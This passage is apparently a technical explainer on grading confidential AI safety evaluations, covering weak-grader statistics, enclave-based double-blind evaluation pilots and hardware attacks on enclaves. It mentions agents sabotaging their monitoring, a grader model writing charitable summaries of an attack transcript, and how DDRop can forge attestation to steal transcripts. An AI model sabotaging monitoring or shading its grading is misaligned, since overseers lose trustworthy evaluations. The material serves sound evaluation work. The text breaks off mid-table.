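The average of the graders' scores beat every individual grader on advice safety and emotional complexity, and came close to the best on boundary safety. It did much worse than the best grader on crisis handling and empathy. The Keemans are right that averaging can hide a dangerous error, but their blanket warning against it is too broad. Apollo also found that averaging different models improved severity scores for coding agents.

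The Keemans suggest instead trusting different graders for different qualities, which requires enough expert labels to know which grader to trust. Eleven replies are too few to establish that for crisis handling. Results from another test may not help either. In a study they cite of replies to users with psychosis, Gemini was the best single grader and did about as well as the whole panel.

A safety evaluator can take the median of three scores instead of the average, which ignores one extreme grader, however lenient it is. An evaluator who mainly worries about missed failures can also flag a transcript if any grader flags it. Suppose three graders each have a recall of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and make their errors independently. A majority vote has a recall of 78% and a specificity of 97%. Flagging on any vote raises recall to 97% but lowers specificity to 73%, so people have to read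 many more false alarms.

Real graders share many of their errors, so the gains would be smaller, and combining votes cannot catch a failure that every grader misses. All three hosted graders scored the reply to the user with the blades at least 4 out of 5 for empathy, so the average, the median and the lowest score would all have been far from the psychologist's 0.

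## What does a weaker grader do to an evaluation's result?

A weak grader misses real failures and raises false alarms. Missed failures lower the reported failure rate and false alarms raise it, so the rate can be too low, too high, or correct only because the errors cancel out. An evaluator who knows how often the grader makes each kind of error can correct the rate, but measuring those errors takes expert labels, which are scarce when few people may read the transcripts. Correcting the rate also doesn't identify the transcripts whose failures the grader missed.

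### How errors change the failure rate

Suppose a share *p* of a model's transcripts contain a failure. A grader with recall *s* correctly flags a share *p*·*s* of all transcripts. If its specificity is *c*, it also wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). The flagged rate *q* is the sum of the two:

*q* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

In this invented example, an evaluation has 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 contain a real failure, so *p* is 2%.

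| | Local grader | Frontier grader |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 97% | 99% |
| Real failures flagged | 12 | 18 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 29 | 10 |
| All flagged transcripts | 41 | 28 |
| Real failures missed | 8 | 2 |

The local grader misses 40% of the failures but still reports twice the true rate, because it wrongly flags some of the many harmless transcripts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel at one particular failure rate, which for the local grader is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.40), or about 7%. Above that rate, the grader reports too few failures. If 30% of the transcripts contained a failure, it would flag only 20%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a weak grader's raw score is at least as high as the true failure rate.

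### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for *p* gives the corrected failure rate:

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for graders. For the local grader, it gives (0.0414 − 0.03)/0.57, or 2%, which is also the frontier grader's corrected rate.

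The corrected rates are not equally precise. If the evaluator knows *s* and *c* exactly, the variance of the corrected rate over *n* transcripts is approximately

*q*(1 − *q*)/(*n*(*s* + *c* − 1)²)

Without the squared term, the formula gives the ordinary variance of a percentage. The correction divides by *s* + *c* − 1, so it magnifies chance fluctuations in the number of flags. The variance is 0.122/*n* for the local grader and 0.034/*n* for the frontier grader, so the local grader needs about 3.6 times as many transcripts for the same precision. With 1,000 transcripts, the 95% margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points for the local grader and 1.1 for the frontier grader.

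Statisticians call *s* + *c* − 1 Youden's J. When J is zero, the grader flags failures and harmless transcripts equally often. The flagged rate is then 1 − *c* whatever the true failure rate is, so the true rate can't be recovered from it. When J is near zero, the correction divides one small, noisy number by another. At a J of 0.1, it multiplies any error in the flagged rate by ten. J can be this low in practice. The recall and specificity of Qwen3.5-4B on ATBench gave a J slightly below zero.

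*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends that evaluators report J with a confidence interval and make weaker claims when J is low. Choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable answer is not an acceptable substitute.

### When the error rates are estimates

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate *s* and *c* from expert labels, which adds uncertainty. Suppose experts label 200 transcripts drawn at random. From those labels alone, the evaluator can estimate the 2% failure rate with a standard error of 1.0 point. If the evaluator uses the labels only to measure the local grader's errors and correct the grader's verdicts on 1,000 other transcripts, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so it would be better to ignore the grader. With the frontier grader, the same method gives a standard error of about 1.0 point, no better than the experts'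 labels alone.

Most of the added uncertainty comes from specificity, because 98% of the transcripts are harmless. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the best split of a fixed number of labels in this example is about 17 harmless transcripts per failure. Adding known failures to the labelled set gives a better measure of recall but does little to improve the estimate of a low failure rate.

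Lee and colleagues also tested when a corrected grader is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot replies, met the condition for this. Even GPT-4.1 mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

### Combining expert labels with machine grades

A better method uses the experts' labels as the main estimate and the grader to adjust it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced this approach, which gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the machine makes its predictions. For a failure rate, the estimate is

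experts' failure rate + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled transcripts − flagged rate on labelled transcripts)

Here λ is a weight that the evaluator chooses. Suppose the experts find 4 failures in 200 random transcripts, a rate of 2%. The local grader flags 10 of the same 200, or 5%, but only 4.1% of a very large number of others. The labelled sample therefore contains more suspicious transcripts than usual, and probably more failures too, so the method lowers the estimate. The best weight for this grader is about 0.28, so the estimate becomes 2% − 0.28 × (5% − 4.1%), or about 1.7%.

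The grader's bias affects both flagged rates equally, so it cancels out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed weight λ. But at λ = 1, the local grader's many false alarms would make the estimate less precise than the experts' labels alone. The best weight therefore shrinks towards zero as the grader gets worse.

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the experts' verdicts and the grader's. With unlimited unlabelled transcripts, the method gives the same precision as having 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many expert labels. That factor is 1.19 for the local grader, which makes 200 labels equivalent to about 238, and 2.35 for the frontier grader, which makes them equivalent to about 470.

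### The factor-of-two limit

A weak grader can save only a limited number of labels, however many transcripts it reads. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the factor is at most two under these assumptions:

- Every verdict is yes or no, and the experts' labels are correct.
- The experts label a random sample, and the grader's other verdicts come from the same kind of transcripts.
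- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the prompt.
- The grader is right at least half of the time, but no more often than the model under test succeeds.

Dorner and colleagues interpret the last assumption to mean that the grader is no more capable than the model it grades. In a safety evaluation, a model "succeeds" when its transcript contains no failure, so the assumption is that the grader makes at least as many errors as the model has failures. The grader's errors are its misses and false alarms, and the model's failures are those the grader misses or catches. Misses count toward both totals, so the assumption holds whenever at least half of the grader's flags are false alarms.

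The local grader meets this condition because it raises 29 false alarms and catches 12 failures. The frontier grader raises 10 false alarms and catches 18 failures, so it can exceed the limit. When failures are rare, the limit can apply even to a grader far more capable than the model under test. If the model fails 2% of the time, the limit applies unless the grader is right more than 98% of the time.

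In their proof, Dorner and colleagues treat the failure rate, the recall and the specificity as unknown. They use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, to calculate the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate of the failure rate can have. This equals the variance of prediction-powered inference with the best weight, so no other unbiased method can do better than 1/(1 − ρ²).

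The second step shows that ρ² is at most one half. Dorner and colleagues use calculus to check every possible maximum, but the best case shows where the limit comes from. In that case, the grader catches every failure and raises exactly one false alarm for each. Every unflagged transcript is then certainly harmless, and every flagged one has a 50% chance of being a failure, which gives it a variance of 1/4. A share 2*p* of the transcripts are flagged, so the remaining variance is *p*/2, which is at least half of the original variance, *p*(1 − *p*). The experts must still resolve that remaining uncertainty, so the grader can at most double the value of their labels.

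The limit is 2/ε, where ε is the number of grader errors divided by the number of model failures, so the limit is higher when the grader makes fewer errors relative to the failures. The frontier grader's errors are 59% of the failures, so its limit is 3.4, and its actual factor is 2.35.

Real savings are often smaller. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged chatbot replies. Using the grader's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the factor, but it still did not exceed two for the strongest models tested.

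An evaluator can avoid the random-sample assumption by choosing which transcripts the experts read. In the invented example, the experts could read all 41 flagged transcripts and a random 159 of the other 959. The standard error would be about 0.8 points, compared with 0.9 for prediction-powered inference and 1.0 for 200 random labels alone. The experts would also have confirmed 12 failures, so this is a better use of their time than labelling at random.

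### The UK institute's framework

Recall and specificity measure how often a grader is wrong but not what causes its errors. The UK AI Security Institute has built a statistical framework that estimates several possible causes together with the result of the evaluation. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe each score as the result of an underlying quality φ:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

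The grader variable is +1 for the language model and −1 for a human, so 2β₁ is the gap between them. The variable for the model under test is coded the same way. For scores from 1 to 10, the framework also estimates the cutpoints on φ that separate one score from the next, so the step from 5 to 6 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10.

The evaluator can also add a term for each combination of grader and model to detect self-preference, and a term for response length to detect a bias towards long answers. Because the framework is Bayesian, it returns a range of plausible values for each effect. It can also group graders into humans and machines, so that the estimate for a grader with few scores also uses scores from the rest of its group. This is useful when experts can label only a few transcripts.

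The institute demonstrates the framework with simulated scores. In one example, the graders mostly agree on which answers are better, but their scores differ by a constant amount. This difference pushes Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, below zero. Alpha rises substantially once the framework removes each grader's average harshness or leniency.

The examples show how to use the framework, but their data are simulated, so they don't show how well it works on real transcripts. The institute has published the software. For confidential work, an evaluator could add a term for whether a transcript is public or secret and let its effect differ between graders and people. This would test whether a grader is harsher or more lenient on secret material, but it would still require experts to label some of it.

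### Error rates from public transcripts

Only cleared people can label secret transcripts, so an evaluator could instead measure a grader's errors on public transcripts and use them to correct the secret results. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the two sets have different failure rates, as long as the grader's recall and specificity are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage because its labelled sample has to represent the transcripts under evaluation.

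Researchers already extrapolate a grader's error rates from small labelled sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 pairs of items and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. It found a recall of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and lists as a limitation its assumption that these rates stay constant.

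The assumption is harder to defend for secret transcripts, which may involve a newer model, more specialised knowledge or subtler failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety graders checked on one model's outputs did worse on other models' outputs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) argues that a grader's calibration, meaning how well its scores match how often it is right, is specific to the kind of material it grades. Checking whether calibration carries over to new material requires labels on that material.

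When failures are rare, small differences in specificity matter a lot. If the local grader's specificity is 97% on public transcripts but 96% on secret ones, the corrected failure rate is 3.7% instead of 2%. A 10-point drop in recall would only lower the 2% to about 1.6%. Experts could check the specificity by labeling 200 harmless secret transcripts, but their estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so they would probably miss the one-point drop that almost doubles the result.

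*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets a grader's error rates vary between groups of transcripts. This is more realistic than using one pair of rates for all transcripts, but each group needs enough evidence of its own. Public labels are useful for choosing and improving a local grader, but to estimate a low failure rate, the evaluator should spend the cleared experts' time on the secret transcripts.

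### Passing a safety threshold

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to show that a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this. The test uses the formula for *q* to convert the limit into a flagged rate, then subtracts a margin for chance and for uncertainty about the grader's errors. The margin keeps the risk of passing an unsafe model at a chosen level, such as 5%.

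Suppose the invented example sets a limit of 5% on the failure rate. The table shows how many of the 1,000 transcripts each grader can flag with the model still passing. The expert labels cover 50 failures and 150 harmless transcripts.

| | Local grader | Frontier grader |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flags | 41 | 28 |
| Most flags allowed if error rates are known exactly | 46 | 42 |
| Most flags allowed if they come from 200 expert labels | 32 | 36 |

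The model's true failure rate is 2%, well below the limit. With the local grader, it would probably pass only if the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly. With the frontier grader, it would probably pass even if the evaluator had to estimate them. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "Oracle Gap". In this example, a weaker grader makes the evaluator more likely to hold back a safe model. If the evaluator trusted the estimates without the extra margin, the larger risk would be passing an unsafe model.

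### Ranking models

A grader that makes many errors can still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model. The difference between two models' flagged rates is then J times the true difference. The local grader would shrink a gap of 1 point to 0.57 points, so it would need more transcripts to detect the gap but would still order the models correctly on average. Dorner and colleagues simulated a grader that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random, and it ranked models on MMLU almost perfectly.

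A weaker grader can reverse the ranking of two models if its error rates depend on which model it is grading. Suppose model A fails in 2% of transcripts, usually in obvious ways, and the grader catches 80% of its failures. Model B fails in 3%, but more subtly, and the grader catches 40%. With a specificity of 97% for both, the grader flags 4.5% of A's transcripts and 4.1% of B's, so B looks safer even though it fails more often.

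Fiedler found a case where grading reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen when Mistral Large graded the answers. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model restored the right order but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. The 95% interval for that lead, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, excluded the true difference. An evaluator comparing two confidential models therefore needs expert labels on both, and may be unable to rank them if the grader is much less accurate on one.

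Weak graders can also penalise a model for being better than they are. If the grader's own answers are the standard, a model loses a point for each question that it gets right and the grader gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that when every model correctly answers all the questions the grader does, and some it doesn't, the grader can completely reverse the models' ranking.

### Finding one severe failure

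Many safety evaluations look for a single event, such as an agent sabotaging its monitoring, and one confirmed case may be enough to delay a release, so recall matters most. If there is only one such transcript, the local grader has a 60% chance of finding it and the frontier grader has a 90% chance. If there are three, the local grader has a 94% chance of finding at least one, provided its misses are independent. But if all three show a type of failure that it always overlooks, it will miss them all.

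A corrected failure rate doesn't show which failures the grader missed. In the first example, the corrected estimate is about 20 failures. Reading the flagged transcripts confirms 12, so about 8 should be among the 959 unflagged transcripts. The correction uses only totals, which would be the same whichever 8 were failures. To find them, the evaluator needs new information from another grader, a different question or a human reader.

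False alarms do less harm in this kind of search, because an expert can read each flagged transcript and dismiss the mistakes. The evaluator can therefore lower the score at which a local grader flags a transcript, as long as cleared experts have time to read all the flagged transcripts. This is a good way to find a rare failure, but the raw flags would give a poor estimate of the failure rate.

Reading transcripts at random is a poor substitute. If experts read 100 of the 959 unflagged transcripts, they have about a 59% chance of finding at least one of the 8 failures. If only one failure remains, the chance is about 10%. If they read 300 random transcripts and find no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which could still leave about 100 failures in an evaluation with 10,000 transcripts.

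An evaluator who can run a modified version of the model can make rare failures more common before experts label the outputs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this for code-writing models, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original model fails. Most of the models studied would have shown no failures if the researchers had used the same 1,024 labels on ordinary outputs. But the estimates were sometimes far too low when the modified model produced few of the original model's kinds of failure. The method also needs access to the model, which an evaluator with only transcripts doesn't have.

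## Can a secure enclave let a strong grader read a confidential transcript?

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. An evaluator could put a transcript and a grader inside one and take out only the verdict. Enclaves already run open-weight models large enough to be strong graders. A closed frontier model is harder to use this way because its owner would have to put the weights into the enclave, and that owner may compete with the company whose model produced the transcript.

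### How an enclave works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that customers of a cloud company normally have to trust it not to look at their data and to run the software they asked for.

An enclave's protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

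Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk.

Large language models run on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. On NVIDIA's recent chips, the main processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, and so do linked GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But *CloakLM* (2026) points out that a model's weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory. The hardware only controls which programs can read them, because encrypting that memory would slow the model down too much.

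The enclave also has to prove which software it is running. As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs these hashes in an attestation report. The report contains a public key that the enclave has just generated, so the evaluator can encrypt data for that enclave. It also contains a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, which stops anyone from presenting an old report as a new one.

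A fingerprint is useful only if the evaluator knows which software it belongs to. Programmers solve this with reproducible builds, in which they publish source code that compiles to exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash, for everyone. Each party compares the report with the hashes it expects and sends its data only if all the hashes match.

A matching hash shows which program is running, but that program could still be unsafe. It could, for example, copy every transcript to the internet. The parties therefore have to read the code, disable remote logins and block or restrict outgoing messages. They also have to trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, which they cannot inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

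### Two parties with secrets

An ordinary enclave hides one customer's data from a cloud company. In an evaluation, the developer wants to hide its weights from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to hide its prompts from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues consider these two protections equally necessary. Both parties can send their secrets to the same enclave if each has approved the program that will handle them.

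Trask and colleagues compare this to two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that takes both balances, outputs the richer person's name and deletes everything else. Each checks that the enclave is running this program before sending their balance.

AI evaluations are more complicated because the code can be secret too. A developer's inference code, which runs the model, may reveal how the model is built. The proposed solution lets each party hide its sensitive lines while the enclave checks that those lines call only approved functions. If none of these functions can send data out, the hidden code can't leak anything directly.

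### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial, which used public stand-ins, with GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's data. The enclave combined an NVIDIA H100 GPU with AMD's SEV-SNP processor technology on Microsoft's cloud.

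*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions. The institute's side could see the model's full architecture, which a company would not accept for a secret model.

Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial showed that two organisations could jointly approve and run a job in an enclave, but neither organisation put any real secrets into it.

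### The 2026 pilot with Gemini

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test with real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* gives the technical details. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models. AVERI tested it on prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test, using its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

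The procedure has seven steps, which the parties carry out with OpenMined's PySyft software:

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
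4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange fake versions of the model or the prompts to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its secrets and its code, with sensitive lines hidden if necessary.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to whichever parties they have chosen.

The enclave was a Google Cloud machine with a single H100 GPU and Intel's TDX processor technology. Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's own staff decrypted and graded the responses.

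### How much slower is an enclave?

*Double Blind Evals* gives the slowdown as less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article and was not measured in the pilot. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger slowdown on the same type of Google machine. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report a third set of figures from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that ran the open-weight GLM-5.1 in an enclave.

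| Source | Model | GPUs | Extra time for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Double Blind Evals*, citing NVIDIA | Not specified | H100 | Under 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | One H100 | 17.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 21.1% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, normal use | Eight H200s | 6.7% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, with tools that record its internal activity | Eight H200s | 33.4% |

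The GPU computes at nearly full speed, and most of the extra time is spent encrypting traffic between it and the main processor. The recording tools add to this time because they make the two chips communicate much more often. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting, but their higher figures suggest they are not hiding the slowdown.

Even a 21% slowdown would matter little for grading. An evaluator can run the grader overnight, and the delay is a small drawback compared with the failures a weak grader would miss.

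### What the pilot left unsolved

The check on hidden code only partly worked for Gemini. Google's inference code uses proprietary components, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering work for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code could not be inspected and was not limited to the approved list.

The parties also had to trust Google's account of what the enclave was running. Google publishes the expected hashes for the operating system and its source code, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because these require private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

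Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave, and some of the code that handled AVERI's prompts was uninspected Google code. Trask and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and plan to address them. The pilot made it much less likely that the prompts would leak into training data by accident, but it offered much weaker protection against Google deliberately looking at them. An evaluator could strengthen that protection by using another company's cloud and an independent verification service.

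The model also had to run on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the largest models need many GPUs. NVIDIA's newer chips can combine up to eight GPUs in one protected group, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) finds that the attestation evidence does not yet cover the software and routing tables that control the connections between the GPUs. Trask and colleagues say their next goal is clusters of many machines.

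The pilot's backers regard human work as the main bottleneck, as in 2024. The organisations still have to negotiate contracts and review each other's code. The backers hope that standard software will eventually make checking an enclave as easy as looking for the lock icon in a web browser.

### Attacks on the chips

Published attacks show that someone who controls a server's software and can briefly reach its hardware can break an enclave's guarantees without the chip manufacturer's help. A cloud company has both kinds of access. This contradicts the claim by Trask and colleagues that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude.

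The TEE.fail attack, made public in October 2025, exploits the fact that the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted traffic. By matching repeated patterns, they recovered the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation reports, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. They could then sign valid-looking reports for software running outside any enclave. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let them run unprotected GPU work that appeared to be protected.

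The manufacturers do not intend to fix this. Intel states in its official announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protections. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues add that Intel cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update. They suggest that users verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific chips whose location they know.

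In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a cheaper attack. It uses a device that costs $159 in parts and that an attacker can install in minutes. The device makes the memory discard selected updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The encryption does not detect this because the old data still decrypts correctly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date system running Intel TDX, the technology the Gemini pilot used.

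An operator could use DDRop to steal a transcript. The operator would start a machine with a program that copies everything it receives, then overwrite the machine's launch measurement with that of the approved software. The chip would sign a report containing the false measurement. The evaluator would check the report, find that the measurement matches and send the transcript. TDX's stricter mode prevents some of the other attacks in the paper, such as reading another customer's memory, but not this one.

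AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology used in the 2024 trial, has been vulnerable to attacks that need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious operator can use software alone to read protected memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* also extracts data from SEV-SNP machines through software. Manufacturers can often patch such flaws, so an evaluator should refuse machines with outdated firmware.

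Mistakes in the surrounding software can make an enclave insecure even when the chip works properly. Meta uses enclaves to run AI features on private WhatsApp messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that the security company Trail of Bits found before launch, eight of them serious. For example, the system loaded some settings after taking its measurements, so an insider could have added malicious code without changing the attestation report. The reports also contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fixed the serious problems and left eight minor ones unfixed.

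The connection to the enclave can also be attacked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can let a user verify a genuine enclave and then redirect the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

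Enclaves still protect transcripts better than a contract alone. A provider that receives a transcript in the ordinary way can read it, and so can a careless employee. To read one inside a well-built enclave, someone has to deliberately tamper with a server or exploit a flaw, which is much harder to excuse if discovered. But a determined operator may succeed, so it matters a great deal who operates the machine.

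### Whose grader goes into the enclave?

The Gemini pilot protected the prompts and the weights while the model answered, but people graded the answers. A frontier model could have graded them inside the enclave only if its own weights were there too. This might add another party, depending on who owns the grader.

| Grader | What the enclave has to hide | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The transcript and rubric from the cloud company | The grader is some months behind the best closed models |
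| Tested developer's own model | The rubric from the developer, and the weights from the evaluator | The grader may favour its own family |
| Another developer's closed model | The transcript and rubric from the grader's owner, and the weights from everyone else | Three organisations have to agree |

The open-weight option is the most practical today. The weights are public, so the enclave only has to hide the transcript from the company that owns the hardware. Pour Demain's test shows that GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, can run this way on eight GPUs. Hugging Face used the successor to GLM-5.1 to analyse the attack on its systems. An evaluator that can't afford such a machine could rent one if its confidentiality rules allow it to use an enclave instead of its own premises. Those rules may not allow this, and for classified material the government decides.

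Google already has a model read private text inside enclaves, according to a summary in sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025). It runs the open-weight Gemma 3 4B in AMD enclaves to summarise users' data, and releases only aggregate statistics with added noise. This task is close to grading, but the model is far too small for long agent transcripts.

Running the tested developer's own model as the grader in an enclave would involve the same two parties as the pilot. Unlike ordinary hosted grading, it would keep the rubric and any reference exploit hidden from the developer. It would also let the evaluator confirm exactly which version of the model did the grading. But an enclave can't make a grader impartial. If GPT-5.6 Sol had read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack in an enclave, its summaries would have been just as charitable.

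### The three-party problem

A closed model from another developer would avoid that conflict of interest, and it would be the strongest grader an evaluator could use. Suppose an evaluator wants Anthropic's best model to grade transcripts that contain OpenAI's raw chain of thought. OpenAI has to be confident that Anthropic can't read the reasoning, and Anthropic has to be confident that neither OpenAI nor the evaluator can copy its weights. The evaluator also has to hide its rubric from OpenAI, and probably from Anthropic.

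The first difficulty is where to put the machine. If it is in Anthropic's data centre, Anthropic's weights are safe, but Anthropic, the company OpenAI most wants to exclude, has physical access to the hardware. If it is at OpenAI, Anthropic's weights are exposed to a rival. The published attacks make physical access a serious objection to either location.

A neutral cloud company is the obvious compromise. Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds already serve closed models, and RAND used them to grade its unpublished biology tests. All three parties would have to trust the cloud company's staff and physical security, but not one another's.

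The second difficulty is the grader's inference code. AVERI could accept some uninspected code from Google because the worst outcome was a leak of test prompts. OpenAI would have more to lose by letting a rival's uninspected code process its models' reasoning. A wrapper made of open software could help by blocking all network access and sending out only the verdict, and only to the evaluator. This would contain the grader's code without anyone having to read it, but only if the wrapper had no flaws like those Trail of Bits found at Meta.

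Anthropic would also have to let its model run where the company can't monitor how people use it. Developers keep and scan conversations partly to detect misuse, which they can't do if an enclave hides the transcript from them. Anthropic might agree to this for a known evaluator and a fixed set of transcripts, but it has little reason to offer such access to everyone.

The third difficulty is negotiation. Every party has to approve the code, so any one of them can stop the evaluation. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments so far, model owners could refuse any research question. They suggest that legislation could limit this right. A third company that gains nothing from the evaluation has even less reason to spend its lawyers' and engineers' time on it.

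Some developers already offer a service with part of the necessary structure. Google's Private AI Compute runs models on Google's servers while shielding users' data from the company. NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of it, including a relay that hides who sent a query and a log for checking which software the servers run. If a developer offered its strongest model to evaluators this way, it would keep control of the weights, and only the transcript would have to move. The company that made the tested model would still have to accept having the transcript processed in a competitor's data centre, with the risk of physical attacks there. The easiest place to start would be with transcripts that contain only the evaluator's own secrets, such as unpublished test questions for a public model, because that company would have no secrets at risk.

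An evaluator could also use an enclave to grade reasoning that it is not allowed to see. The developer would put the raw chain of thought inside, and the evaluator would receive only scores. This would greatly expand the evaluator's access, but nobody outside the developer could check the scores against the text. To measure the grader's recall and specificity, a few experts would still need permission to read a sample.

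## What can redaction, encrypted computation and no-retention contracts offer?

An evaluator with neither a strong local grader nor a trusted enclave can remove the secrets from a transcript, encrypt it so that the grader's host can't read it, or sign a contract that forbids the host from keeping it. Only the contract lets a frontier grader read a full transcript today, but the evaluator has to trust the host with everything in it. Redaction hides some secrets but can remove evidence the grader needs. Encrypted computation can hide everything, but a tiny model takes more than an hour to read one prompt this way.

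### Redaction and rewriting

In plain redaction, a local model replaces each secret with a placeholder and a hosted model reads the rest. The local model can instead write a new prompt that asks for the same help without the private details. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on chatbot requests. In its pipeline, the hosted model answers the new prompt, and the local model uses that answer and the original request to write the final reply.

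The test used 237 real requests, such as job applications and business emails, each with about three private details. Quality is the share of replies that a judge model rated at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 reply. Leakage is the average share of a request's private details that reached the hosted model.

| Method | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
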